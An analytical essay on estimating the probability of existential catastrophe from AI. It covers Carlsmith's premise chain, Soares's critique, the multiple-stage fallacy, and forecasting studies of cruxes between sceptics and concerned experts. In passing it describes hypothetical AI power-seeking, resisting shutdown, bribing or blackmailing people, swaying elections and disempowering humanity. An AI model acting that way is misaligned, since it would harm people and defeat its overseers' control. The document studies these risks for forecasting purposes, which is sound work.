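Their answers also depend on the form of the question. Multiplying their median answers gives 0.2%, but they put the overall chance of catastrophe at 1%. In a separate set of questions, they gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070 and, if it arrived, a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AI by 2200. Together, these imply a 2.4% chance of catastrophe by this route alone. The later deadline and the change in wording may each explain much of the difference.

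Carlsmith lowered his own estimate only a little in response, because the superforecasters' written arguments had not persuaded him. He reasoned that he had to lower it somewhat, since higher estimates from them would have made him more confident in his view.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded Soares's institute, argues that people who break an event into many stages tend to underestimate its probability. He calls this the multiple-stage fallacy, and Jeff Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes his reasons before replying to them:

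- People multiply the probabilities they hold today, when they should assume at each stage that all the earlier ones have happened. Even those who know the rule don't change their minds enough when they only imagine the earlier stages.
- They leave out other routes to the same outcome.
- They avoid extreme probabilities, so a long enough list will make anything look unlikely, and a sceptic will be tempted to lengthen it.

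Yudkowsky's example is Nate Silver's six-stage breakdown of Donald Trump's path to the 2016 Republican nomination. He suspects that Silver pictured the later stages as they looked at the outset, not as they would look after Trump had got through the earlier ones.

Soares applies the objection to Carlsmith. Someone who tries to be "reasonably uncertain" about each of n steps will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between these figures, and Soares worries that it owes more to the number of steps than to the evidence. (Sceptics in the 2023 debate used the number of steps as an argument for a low forecast.)

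Dependence between the steps can change the answer severalfold. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) discusses survival in terms of layers of protection, where the risk depends on the layers' number and independence. If four independent layers each have a 50% chance of failing, and catastrophe follows only if all four fail, the risk is 6.25%.

Now suppose that the layers all depend on how seriously companies and governments take the danger. There is an even chance that they are careful, in which case each layer has a 10% chance of failing, and an even chance that they are careless, in which case each has a 90% chance. Taken alone, each layer still fails half the time. But the chance that all four fail is

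0.5 × 0.9⁴ + 0.5 × 0.1⁴ = 32.8%

which is more than five times as high. A chain of premises gives the same answer if each one is properly conditional. The first layer has a 50% chance of failing, but its failure would be strong evidence of carelessness, so the chance for the second is 82%. It is 89% for the third and 90% for the fourth, and the four figures multiply to 32.8%.

### Whether people can condition properly

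The standard reply to the objection is that multiplying conditional probabilities gives the right answer however closely the steps depend on one another. Kaufman, whose estimate of the chance that cryonics would work was Yudkowsky's other example, points out that he had made every step conditional on the earlier ones. He also thinks breaking up a problem is useful in general, and cites businesses that estimate what share of visitors will become customers by multiplying the rates for each stage of a sale. Those businesses can observe how many people pass each stage, but nobody has such data on AI takeover.

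The reply is correct about the formula, but it doesn't show that people can supply the right numbers. In the four-layer example, someone who understands the principle but raises the later figures only to 60%, 65% and 70% gets less than 14%, under half the right answer. Kaufman concedes that it is hard to take in imagined news fully, and that this is a reason to trust such predictions less.

Estimates from three people give some evidence of how large the error is for Carlsmith's argument. Soares estimated the risk at 77% using a version with three premises and at 69% using the full six. Daniel Kokotajlo's premises multiply to 44%, but his stated total is 65%. Both thought the fallacy was real, so they may have been looking for a gap, yet their figures differ by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.5. Carlsmith's own three-premise version gives 4.6%, slightly less than his longer version, but he wrote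 it later and tried to keep the two consistent. The bias could be much larger for people with very low totals, because a low total can be too low by a larger factor than a high one.

It seems unlikely, then, that the number of steps explains why Soares's estimate is so much higher than Carlsmith's. On the three-premise version, it is about 17 times as high:

| | Carlsmith | Soares | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
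| APS systems are feasible by 2070 | 65% | 85% | 1.3 |
| Aligning them is much harder than building attractive misaligned ones | 35% | 95% | 2.7 |
| The misaligned systems cause an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% | 4.8 |

The largest ratio is in the last row, and the two men discuss why they differ there. Soares expects few warnings, because he thinks an AI system able to do a trillion dollars of damage would probably be able to kill everyone. He also expects people to waste any warning they get, as he thinks they did with COVID-19, which cost trillions without leading governments to ban risky research on viruses. Carlsmith answers with Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, much smaller disasters that changed nuclear policy. He imagines an AI system that kills 50 million people before anyone stops it, and expects bans and intense international cooperation to follow. Soares accepts that such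 an event might change minds but doubts that it will happen. Whether a serious but survivable failure comes first is therefore a much better candidate for a crux between them than the length of the argument.

Carlsmith conceded part of the point about dependence. He told Soares that he was considering a higher figure for premise 5, because a world that had already suffered a trillion dollars of damage might well lose control entirely. Doubling the figure to 80% would raise his total to 10.3%. He thought other steps were less closely linked, since the technical difficulty of alignment has little obvious connection with when APS systems arrive. He found it most plausible that if the first few steps came true as the people making the argument had predicted, one should trust them more about the rest.

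### Other routes, and hidden steps

Carlsmith agrees that his product is a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. For example, researchers might build APS systems out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. In his reply to Soares, he doubts that they make up more than half of the total risk from power-seeking AI. If they made up half, his 5% would become 10%, so these cases alone can't explain the difference from 77% either.

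Estimating the total directly also has problems. A reader of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, a forum post presenting the argument, objected that a 5% risk means 95% confidence that there will be no such disaster, which seemed far too confident. Restating the estimate this way is a fair test of intuition, but it gives no reason to prefer one intuition to the other. Carlsmith replied in the discussion of the draft that leaving a claim whole can hide how many things it requires. His example, in the exchange with Soares, is a prediction that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats them. Someone who judged this as a single event could easily overlook how improbable it is.

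*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that listing many routes to catastrophe can produce the opposite error. Ten independent routes with a 10% chance each make catastrophe about 65% likely. A writer who wants a high estimate can therefore add routes, just as a sceptic can add steps to lower it.

### Survival as a chain

Carlsmith tried to correct for the framing by rewriting his argument in positive terms, as a list of six ways humanity could avoid catastrophe. Soares objects that this doesn't help, because any one item on the list is enough for survival, so someone who gives each an even chance will put survival at 63 in 64. He wants people to also write survival as a series of things that must all go right. In his example, humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare (50%), the technical problem is fairly easy (75%) and the research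 community is competent (60%), which multiplies to a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares says these figures are not his own.

Comparing the two chains is a good way to find errors that neither would reveal alone. Someone who found both sets of numbers plausible would be assigning a 5% probability to catastrophe and 22.5% to survival. The two should add up to about 100%, so at least one chain must be badly wrong.

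As an estimate, though, the survival chain is weaker than Carlsmith's. He replied that people might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, or that a mediocre research community might solve the problem if it is easy. The three conditions are indicators of survival, but multiplying their probabilities to get 22.5% treats them as necessary steps. If humanity were certain to survive with all three and had an even chance otherwise, the probability of survival would be 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.5, or 61%. The steps in the catastrophe argument are closer to necessary, since it is hard to see how AI systems could permanently disempower humanity without first doing great damage.

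### When the premises are uncertain

Carlsmith's wide ranges raise a further question, which is whether multiplying best guesses gives the right total when the guesses themselves are uncertain. For two premises with uncertain probabilities p and q, where q already assumes that the first premise is true, the average of the product is:

E[p × q] = E[p] × E[q] + Cov(p, q)

E means the average over the possible values of p or q, and the covariance, Cov(p, q), is positive if p and q tend to be high together. If they are unrelated, the covariance is zero and multiplying the averages is exactly right, however uncertain p and q are. The product can therefore be wrong if a best guess is a median or a most likely value instead of an average, or if the same unknown affects several premises at once, as carelessness did in the four-layer example.

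Uncertainty about the premises also makes the possible totals very lopsided. Suppose each of six premises is equally likely to deserve a probability of 20% or 90%, independently of the others. The average for each is 55%, and the average total is 0.55⁶, or 2.8%. Yet 57 of the 64 possible combinations give less than that, and the median total is only 0.6%, because a low figure reduces the product by more than a high one can make up for. Someone with these estimates could correctly say that the risk is probably below 1%, but their overall probability of catastrophe should still be 2.8%, because it must include the few combinations in which the risk is much higher.

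Confusing these two statements can produce misleadingly low estimates. Forty-two readers of online forums about AI risk gave probabilities for a version of Carlsmith's premises, and a simulation combined their answers at random 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and the geometric mean of the odds corresponded to a risk of 1.6%, but the ordinary average was about 9.6%. The overall probability cannot be 1.6%, because around one result in twenty was 50% or more, and those alone add at least 2.5 percentage points to the average. The spread is still useful for deciding what to investigate. The answer that best separated low results from high ones was whether people could contain an AI system trying to take over.

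Combining the answers at random also assumes that they are unrelated, and among Carlsmith's reviewers they clearly are not. Ten reviewers gave figures for all six premises. The product of their average answers is 7.6%, but the average of their individual products is 17%. Reviewers who gave one premise a high probability tended to give the others high probabilities too, and mixing answers from different reviewers removes that correlation. Multiplying medians is also unreliable. The product of the ten reviewers' medians is 12.8%, about twice the median of their products, whereas for the superforecasters the product of the medians was only a fifth of their stated total.

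A forecaster averaging over their own uncertainty has to use the ordinary average to be consistent, but probability theory doesn't determine how much weight to give each of ten different people. Rosenberg and colleagues use the geometric mean of odds to find a compromise between two participants. For the ten reviewers, that method would give 2.2%, or almost 8% without Thorstad.

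## A structured debate between sceptics and the concerned

Carlsmith and Soares wrote long replies to each other and traced much of their disagreement to one possible event, a serious but survivable AI failure. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute attempted something similar with 22 people, using moderators, regular video calls and numerical forecasts. Blake and Yael took part in this debate. Rosenberg and colleagues published their report on it in March 2024. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), a later version with two additional authors, appeared in *Risk Analysis*. Its subtitle replaces the "potential and pitfalls" of adversarial collaboration with its "limits", a better fit for the results.

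The researchers considered four explanations for why the 2022 tournament had not brought the two sides closer. People might not have engaged properly with each other's arguments. The two sides might expect different things to happen by 2030, or similar things by 2030 but different things later. Or their general outlooks might differ so much that they would disagree about many subjects besides AI.

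### Who took part

The institute chose 11 "sceptics" from the tournament who had put the probability of AI extinction by 2100 below 1% and written good explanations. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts. To find 11 "concerned" participants, it asked staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, to recommend people likely to put the probability of existential catastrophe above 10%. It then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. Several of the people it found had good forecasting records.

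"Sceptic" is a slightly misleading label, because many of the sceptics considered their own forecasts worryingly high. One thought that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance.

Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the debate and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics had extra reading, including Holden Karnofsky's essays on why this could be the most important century in history, and most of them attended three question sessions with specialists on AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes. The institute moderated about 35 of these calls, and most of the remaining discussion was on a private forum.

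Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. Every two weeks, the staff turned about 11 of the most promising into forecasting questions, 33 in all, and asked participants to spend ten minutes on each. They then wrote four questions more rigorously and asked participants to spend about an hour on each.

### How little the forecasts moved

| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median | Mean | Range |
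|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, start | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.0000001% to 3% |
| Sceptics, end | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned, start | 25% | 28.4% | 4% to 65% |
| Concerned, end | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six attributed this to the political response to AI, which had grown quickly after GPT-4's release in March 2023. One dropped from 60% to 30%, partly because leading figures in the field had signed a public statement about the danger. The effects of the news and the debate are hard to separate, though. Another participant had left regulation out of their original model and went from 21% to 18% after thinking about it more carefully, which the debate may have encouraged.

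Five sceptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them, not counting a sixth rise that corrected a typing error. The sceptics' median forecast rose but their mean fell, so they did not clearly move towards the concerned group.

This result may be normal for adversarial collaboration. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* covers scholars who had taken part in such projects. About 34% reported that their beliefs had shifted, 24% that they had not, and about 41% gave a more complicated answer. At least some of those scholars had run studies together and had new results to argue about, whereas the 2023 participants had only each other's arguments and two months of news.

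### Whether they understood each other

At the end, the institute asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side, and the two groups gave similar lists. Both knew that the sceptics thought killing every human would be very difficult and distrusted theories without real examples. Both also knew that the concerned group pointed to rapid progress, the difficulty of alignment and commercial pressure to be careless. Blake, a sceptic, wrote the concerned group's case in character, complaining of the sceptics' "smug dismissiveness". Rosenberg and colleagues take this as moderate evidence that misunderstanding was not the main cause of the disagreement.

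The sceptics' account of the concerned group's views left out an important argument, as a reader points out in the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study. The argument, which came first on the concerned group's own list, is that humanity survives only if many things go right. The concerned participants did include its counterpart when they summarised the sceptics, whose leading argument is that extinction requires many things to go wrong. Teshi, one of the concerned, called the two approaches "default-success" and "default-failure".

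Soares had asked people to write out both chains because the choice between them can change an estimate so much. The sceptics may have understood the individual arguments about AI but not seen why someone would start by assuming that things go badly. Some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them, although seven of the 11 sceptics and six of the 11 concerned said they were satisfied with the other group.

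### The best cruxes for each side

The two tables below show the questions with the highest median value of information (VOI) for each group, except one about economic growth with a 2070 deadline. All figures, including the percentage of the maximum (POM), are medians, and "catastrophe" means existential catastrophe from AI by 2100.

**Concerned participants**

| Event by 2030 | Chance | Catastrophe if yes | Catastrophe if no | POM | Sceptics' POM |
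|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers say their estimate of the risk has halved | 20% | 6% | 32.4% | 2.43% | 0% |
| Two major powers are in a declared war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 18.9% | 2.04% | 0% |
| METR question, one-hour version | 25% | 25% | 22.8% | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| METR question, ten-minute version | 40% | 20% | 12% | 1.74% | 0.05% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 23.8% | 1.51% | 0.01% |

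**Sceptics**

| Event by 2030 | Chance | Catastrophe if yes | Catastrophe if no | POM | Concerned POM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tournament's median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 5% | 1% | 0.02% | 1.15% | 0.43% |
| Top superforecasters are over 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 20% | 0.75% | 0.19% | 0.45% | 0% |
| An AI has, on its own initiative, heavily influenced a democratic election | 0.3% | 1% | 0.10% | 0.03% | 0.09% |
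| Developers try to disable a costly AI system after it seeks power | 5% | 0.20% | 0.12% | 0.04% | 0.38% |
| The US and China belong to a well-funded international body for AI safety | 15% | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.03% | 0.71% |

No question appears in both tables. The concerned group mostly wanted to know whether alignment research was succeeding. The sceptics wanted to know whether anyone could build a weapon that could kill everyone, and whether AI systems would seek power in practice. Research that answered one side's questions would therefore often not change the other side's views.

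The separation is less complete when questions are ranked by POM instead of VOI. The METR question is then second on the sceptics' list and fifth on the concerned group's.

Individual participants often had a crux that was more informative for them than their group's best cruxes. For half of the concerned, the best question gave them at least 5.3% of the information an oracle could, and for half of the sceptics it gave at least 9.5%. Rosenberg and colleagues also present this 5–10% as the share of the disagreement that a single near-term crux could explain. But it measures how much each person expects to learn, which might not reduce the disagreement. The figures are probably also too high, since the highest of more than 30 hurried answers is often the one most inflated by error.

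### Following one's own side

Each group's top question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned participants would have cut their forecast from 25% to 6% if three of the five alignment researchers (Soares was among the five) had halved theirs. The median sceptic would not have changed their forecast. Gus, a sceptic, said, "They seem to think very differently to me," and would want to know their reasons first. The concerned group gave slightly more weight to superforecasters than the sceptics gave to alignment researchers.

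Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that participants planned to copy their friends. More likely, participants assumed that if people whose judgement they trusted had changed their minds by 2030, some convincing evidence must have appeared. That is sensible, but it makes these questions rather uninformative as cruxes, because they don't specify the evidence. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters from the tournament, so asking them about its median superforecaster comes close to asking whether they will change their own minds.

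Two other questions in the tables have the same weakness. A panel of superforecasters would decide whether deadly technology was on its way, and a panel picked by the concerned side would decide whether someone had solved alignment.

### Popular questions that scored zero

Six questions had a median VOI of zero in both groups. One was whether the US economy would grow by an average of at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030. More than half the participants in each group thought this had little to do with AI risk, and some pointed out that growth had exceeded 4% in the late 1990s without help from AI.

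Another question was whether the US government would require companies to test AI systems before deployment. The concerned group's median forecast was 80% and the sceptics' was 10%, the widest such gap on any question in the study. Neither group's median member would have changed their forecast of catastrophe in response to the answer, so the question is useless as a crux for most of them, though it would be good for comparing the two sides' political judgement.

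Both groups considered "instrumental convergence" important. This is the idea that AI systems with very different aims will all find it useful to gain resources and avoid shutdown. It was more surprising that a question about whether four peer-reviewed papers would demonstrate it scored zero. One concerned participant thought such a demonstration would be easy to produce, and another thought that everything depended on who judged it.

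Value of information (VOI) can't be negative, so a median of zero means that at least half the group expected to learn nothing, though the others may have expected to learn something. "No change" is also an easy answer to give when there are only ten minutes to respond. The zeros are good evidence that most participants did not find these particular questions informative, but weaker evidence that the underlying subjects are uninformative.

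### Asking the same thing twice

The institute asked about the METR finding in a ten-minute version and a one-hour version, with only slight differences in wording. The concerned group's median probability for the finding was 40% in the ten-minute version and 25% in the one-hour version. The sceptics' median probability of catastrophe given that finding was 0.25% in the shorter version and 1% in the longer one.

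It also asked twice about "escalating warning shots", meaning two separate events in which AI systems kill large and increasing numbers of people. The concerned group's median forecast of catastrophe after such events was 37% in the ten-minute version and 17% in the one-hour version, compared with their usual 25%. For the median pair of opponents, the question went from slightly convergent to slightly divergent.

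The more rigorous wording may account for some of these changes, and more thought presumably improved the answers. But 29 of the 33 short questions never got a longer version, and nobody knows how many of their scores would have stayed about the same if they had. The groups were also so small that Rosenberg and colleagues could reliably distinguish only a few of the top questions from the rest.

### Red and green flags

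The warning shots would have raised the sceptics' forecast of catastrophe the most, from a median of 0.1% to 1.3% in the longer version of the question. An AI that influenced an election by itself would have raised it nearly as much. The warning-shot question still ranked low as a crux because the sceptics gave such events only about a 0.25% chance.

The sceptics' green flags (events that would make them less worried) were signs that AI progress was slowing. If annual corporate investment in AI fell to a quarter of its 2021 level, their median forecast would halve to 0.05%. Many of them expected AI to become extremely powerful after 2100, so a delay would make catastrophe before then even less likely.

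War between major powers was a red flag for the concerned group. Their green flags included a theoretical solution to alignment, which would reduce their forecast to 2%, and an enforced international pause in AI research of at least six months, which would reduce it to 9%. Their forecast would also fall to 8% if someone built a capable language model that never described violence, whatever the prompt, and could explain in theory why it never would. Several said they cared about the theory because it would mean that researchers finally understood how such models work, and the violence itself hardly mattered to the group.

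### What would bring the two sides together

The METR question was the best convergent crux, expected to remove about 5% of the gap for the median pair. Counting both versions, it ranked first for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of opponents. Most of the expected reduction comes from the case in which evaluators find nothing by 2030 and the concerned participants' median forecast falls from 25% to 22.8%.

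The concerned participants disagreed about which way a positive finding should move their forecasts. Xander would have added ten points because dangerous AI would be arriving sooner. Zoe would have been slightly reassured that evaluators were good enough to catch it. Riley thought a stronger political response might offset the shorter time available. As a result, a few pairs of opponents could expect the answer to move their forecasts further apart.

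Some pairs scored much higher than 5%. Flint, a sceptic, gave the finding a 1% chance and Riley gave it 55%. The published score for this pair is a 23% reduction in disagreement, but that score depends on a compromise probability of 10%. With Riley's 55%, the expected reduction is only about 2%.

The runner-up was whether the computing power needed to match the best results in a major area of AI would fall by a factor of 100 within a month. Nearly everyone considered this a bad sign, because it would probably mean that an AI system had learned to improve itself. Answering the question would remove only 1.4% of the median pair's disagreement.

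### What would drive them apart

The strongest divergent crux was whether alignment researchers would halve their estimates. For the median pair, it would increase disagreement by 10.3%. Riley's estimate of the probability of catastrophe was 30%, and would fall to 15% if the researchers halved theirs and rise to 33.8% if they did not. Claire, a sceptic, put the probability at 0.0000001% in every case.

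Rosenberg and colleagues describe divergent cruxes as questions whose answers the groups interpret differently. That is true here, since Riley would react to the researchers and Claire would ignore them, but it does not explain why they would diverge. If Claire never moves, the gap between them depends only on Riley, whose forecast should stay at 30% on average. Riley therefore expects almost no change in the disagreement. The expected increase arises because Riley gives the event a 20% chance, Claire gives it 1%, and the compromise is below 5%. The compromise gives more weight than Riley does to the event not happening, which would disappoint Riley and widen the gap.

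The same reasoning explains much of the ranking. The sceptics' median probability was lower than the concerned group's on 30 of the 37 questions, and on those questions the compromise gives extra weight to "no". A pair will then tend to converge if "no" would reassure the concerned participant, as with the METR question, and to diverge if "no" would be a disappointment.

The published scores mostly follow this pattern. Advanced robotics, a major war and rapid gains in efficiency are convergent, while a package of AI policies, a pause in research and a theoretical solution to alignment are divergent. Whether a question counts as convergent or divergent therefore often results from the sceptics' general expectation that dramatic events, good or bad, won't happen by 2030.

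The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that people who disagree a lot probably have no single question that would greatly reduce their disagreement, because otherwise they would already disagree less. This is true only if they agree on how likely the event in the question is. Alice and Bob, the imaginary pair with the ideal crux, were 39 points apart almost entirely because they expected different rates of economic growth. The 2023 participants also disagreed about the likelihood of many events, such as 40% against 1% on the short METR question, but they had no event that both sides would accept as settling most of the matter.

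### Explosive growth

The fourth longer-term question was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070. The concerned participants gave this a median chance of 43% and the sceptics 2%. The lowest answer among the concerned (15%) was higher than the highest among the sceptics (11.2%). For the concerned group, this was the most informative question in the study. Its POM was 8.9%, nearly four times that of the most informative question about 2030 for that group.

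Six of the 11 concerned participants thought such growth would make catastrophe less likely, and five thought it would make catastrophe more likely. Among the sceptics, two expected less risk, five expected more and four expected no difference.

Some participants would be reassured if AI transformed the economy for a whole year without disaster, because they reasoned that it must then be under fairly good control. Xander pointed out that AI would probably have surpassed humans by then without killing them. The others saw the economic growth as proof of how powerful AI had become. Hank, a sceptic, worried that a world sharing the same new technology might be easier to disrupt.

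The group medians don't show this split. The concerned group's median forecast of catastrophe is 26% with explosive growth and 19.8% without it, which suggests that the group saw growth as bad news, although most of its members saw it as good news. Economists and AI researchers often debate whether AI will cause such growth. Rosenberg and colleagues recommend putting more of that effort into what the growth would imply for the risk, which seems right, since even the concerned participants disagree about that.

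### The next thousand years

At one participant's suggestion, the institute also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over a longer period. These included extinction, AI halving the human population, and average well-being falling below 4 on a ten-point scale because of AI. The medians for at least one of them happening were:

| | Before 2100 | 2100 to 2200 | 2200 to 3023 | At any time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
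| Concerned | 35% | 3% | 1% | 40% |
| Sceptics | 7.6% | 12% | 20% | 30% |

(The sceptics' separate periods add up to almost 40% instead of 30%, because each figure is a median of its own.)

Rosenberg and colleagues emphasise how close 40% and 30% are. These figures are close because the question covers a wider set of bad outcomes and a longer period, and the wider set of outcomes narrowed the gap more. At the start of the study, the concerned group's median for existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 250 times the sceptics'. With the wider set of outcomes and the same deadline, it was less than five times as high. Extending the deadline to 3023 reduced the ratio to 1.3. The two groups therefore disagree about more than the timing of the same catastrophe. Much of what the sceptics fear is a future in which people survive but fare badly.

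The concerned group gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause human extinction before 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.02%. For extinction as an accidental effect of AI's actions, the figures were 3% and 0.01%. The two groups were much closer on the chance of people deliberately using AI to wipe out humanity, at 0.5% and 0.03%. The sceptics were more pessimistic about a collapse in well-being caused by human misuse of AI, giving it a 4% chance against the concerned group's 2%.

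When asked in what year AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group gave a median of 2045 and the sceptics 2450. Three sceptics answered "never". Yet the sceptics also expected AI to surpass humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. In follow-up calls and written comments, they explained the wait of three and a half centuries in several ways:

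- A long tail of important tasks might still need people, as it had with self-driving cars.
- Robots could take much longer to develop than software, and an AI system would need physical abilities to gather real power.
- AI might run out of useful text to learn from. Two sceptics would expect faster progress if it could learn from sensory data as humans do.
- People might decide not to use powerful AI widely, or find it too expensive. The sceptics gave this a 20% chance by 2100 and the concerned 4%.

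The concerned participants replied that an AI system could hire, bribe or blackmail people to do its physical work, and that AI as capable as a human researcher would quickly speed up the development of better AI.

The groups also disagreed about what an advanced AI system would want. The sceptics argued that only a small share of possible goals are dangerous, and that a system trained on human writing would probably absorb human values. Blake observed that people dislike cockroaches but have never tried to hunt down every last one. Teshi instead pointed to how humans have reshaped most of the planet's surface for their own purposes, without any particular wish to harm other mammals. Stella added that even if most AI systems had modest goals, somebody would eventually build one with unlimited goals, and the others might be unable to stop it.

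These arguments are much more fundamental than the questions for 2030, and they probably explain more of the gap. But the long-range numbers call for even more caution than the others, because no forecaster has a track record over a thousand years, and several participants stressed how little confidence they had in their long-range forecasts.

### Different starting points

Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that humans would go extinct after surviving for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned thought it was the claim that humans could live safely alongside something more intelligent, given that humans had wiped out large mammals on most continents after arriving there.

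Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the dispute is partly about what counts as evidence. The concerned participants put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics preferred to ask how often similar things had happened before.

Readers of the institute's summary challenged this conclusion. One objected that nobody had shown that the concerned participants trust long arguments in general, and that trusting them only for AI might be special pleading. Another thought the preference came from the position the concerned participants were defending, because anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, whereas a sceptic can point to the past. The institute hopes to find out whether the same difference appears in debates on other subjects, which would help decide between these explanations.

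A third, harsher comment was that if an argument fails to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records, its supporters should conclude that it isn't good enough, especially when being right would make them some of the most important people in history. The point about motives is fair, but the one about track records is weaker because those records come from short-range questions, and accuracy on such questions in the 2022 tournament did not correlate with beliefs about existential risk.

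There may also be simpler differences in temperament. The sceptics spent longer on each question, met more deadlines and answered emails more readily. Some early reviewers guessed that the concerned participants were more open to new experiences, but nobody measured openness or conscientiousness.

### Eleven people on each side

The institute picked participants because they disagreed, so the gap between the groups does not measure how divided experts are in general. Nearly all the sceptics were generalists, while all the concerned were specialists or researchers who knew the field, so a difference between the groups could reflect their views on AI, their training or their social circles. The study therefore does not show how sceptical AI researchers would compare with concerned ones.

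Open Philanthropy funded the study, recommended many of the concerned participants and some of the sceptics' reading, and supplied one of the specialists who answered their questions. Its recommendations probably gave the concerned side capable advocates, which makes the lack of persuasion more informative. But the group also reflects one network's view of who argues the case well, and other people who fear AI might have chosen different cruxes.

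With 11 people in a group, one person's answer can determine a median, and the medians in a row of the published tables often come from different people, so some rows look impossible. On the ten-minute METR question, the concerned group's median forecast of catastrophe was 20% if the finding occurred and 12% if it did not, but their initial overall median was 25%. By the law of total probability, one person's overall forecast would have to lie between their two conditional forecasts.

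A group can produce them without anyone being inconsistent. Imagine three people who all give the event an even chance:

| | Catastrophe if yes | Catastrophe if no | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 40% | 12% | 26% |
| Second person | 20% | 30% | 25% |
| Third person | 10% | 5% | 7.5% |
| Median | 20% | 12% | 25% |

Each person's overall forecast is the correct average of their two conditional forecasts, and the medians match those in the study. Different people may also have answered different questions. For example, only nine of the 11 sceptics gave a forecast on the alignment researchers. Possibly no participant gave the combination of median forecasts shown in the tables, so any estimate of how a crux would change a typical participant's mind has to start from the individual forecasts.

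## Interviewing experts to find better questions

In the 2023 debate, participants looked for cruxes while arguing with an opponent. Between May 2022 and October 2023, McCaslin and colleagues looked for them through interviews instead. They asked 24 people, one at a time and for about an hour each, what would change their own minds. They then turned the answers into forecasting questions and tested whether these were more informative than the AI questions people were already forecasting online.

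Twenty-one of the interviewees were experts on AI or existential risk, and three were superforecasters. The researchers found the experts through their funder and their own contacts and did not expect them to be representative. Thirteen of the 21 experts put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 above 10%, and only one put it below 1%.

### One interview

The interviewer explained conditional trees in a few minutes, then asked for a forecast of the ultimate question, which was whether the human population would fall below 5,000 before 2100 with AI as a direct or proximate cause. Next, the interviewee brainstormed events that could happen by an early date, usually 2030, and would raise this forecast a lot. Each event had to be at least 10% likely. The interviewee picked the best one, or joined several with "and" or "or", then forecast extinction again, assuming it had happened.

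They repeated this for two later dates, usually 2050 and 2070. The later events could build on the earlier ones, so the tree followed a single path of increasingly bad signs. If someone's forecast was already very high, the interviewer sometimes asked for reassuring events instead. On average, an event multiplied the interviewee's starting forecast by 1.89.

One interviewee's tree had these three events:

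- By 2030, AI locks many people out of some important area of life, for example by putting them on a blacklist. This causes significant harm, and the response is inadequate.
- By 2050, powerful AI systems control many things in the physical world, with lethal results such as a war that they cause. The response is again inadequate.
- By 2070, nobody has built an aligned AGI.

None of these is precise enough to forecast, so a team of question writers gave each one specific criteria. The first is met if any one of five conditions holds. For example, AI systems might freeze the assets of 1% of a country's people for a year, or prevent 5% of a democracy's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. The second requires AI systems to kill more than a million people within a year without any human intending it. A panel of experts must then find, within two years, that the world's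 response has reduced the chance of a repeat by less than 10%. The third depends on tests of knowledge, programming and alignment, and on a survey of safety researchers.

Some of the meaning changed along the way. The first question no longer includes an inadequate response, and the answer to the third would also be "yes" if nobody had built AGI of any kind. Another interviewee had simply proposed the event of someone building an APS system, the kind of AI in Carlsmith's argument. The writers made the question depend on whether Carlsmith was at least 90% confident that one existed.

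### From 75 questions to 13

The interviews produced 75 questions, although about 15 of them were never fully worded. Eight superforecasters spent roughly a minute on each. Five colleagues of the researchers, who knew the concerned experts' views well, ranked the questions on the experts' behalf. The researchers used these results to choose 11 questions for a longer survey, and later added two more. The superforecasters were to spend about 20 minutes on each question in this survey.

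They also surveyed 11 concerned experts, who had less time and answered either three or six questions each. As a check, the researchers had included two questions chosen at random from those that both groups of raters had placed in the bottom half. One of these, about AI systems buying goods on their own, ranked second among the experts' 2030 questions. The colleagues were evidently poor substitutes for experts on the 2030 questions, and the first round may have eliminated other questions that the experts would have found informative.

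The eight superforecasters had already taken part in the 2023 debate as sceptics, and the experts came from its list of possible participants. The two studies therefore can't independently confirm each other's findings about what sceptics or concerned people find informative.

### The comparison with forecasting platforms

For comparison, the researchers took ten AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold Markets, two popular forecasting platforms. They mostly chose the questions with the most participants, but left out any that asked directly about AI causing extinction and limited how many came from well-known authors. The table gives each group's mean percent of maximum (POM) for some of the questions. A dash means the experts did not rate the question.

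| Event | Deadline | Source | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people and the response is ineffectual | 2050 | Interview | 6.34% | – |
| AI shuts many people out of banking, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs ("administrative disempowerment") | 2030 | Interview | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | Interview | 1.68% | 0.64% |
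| Developers try to disable a costly AI system after it seeks power | 2050 | Interview | 1.59% | 3.00% |
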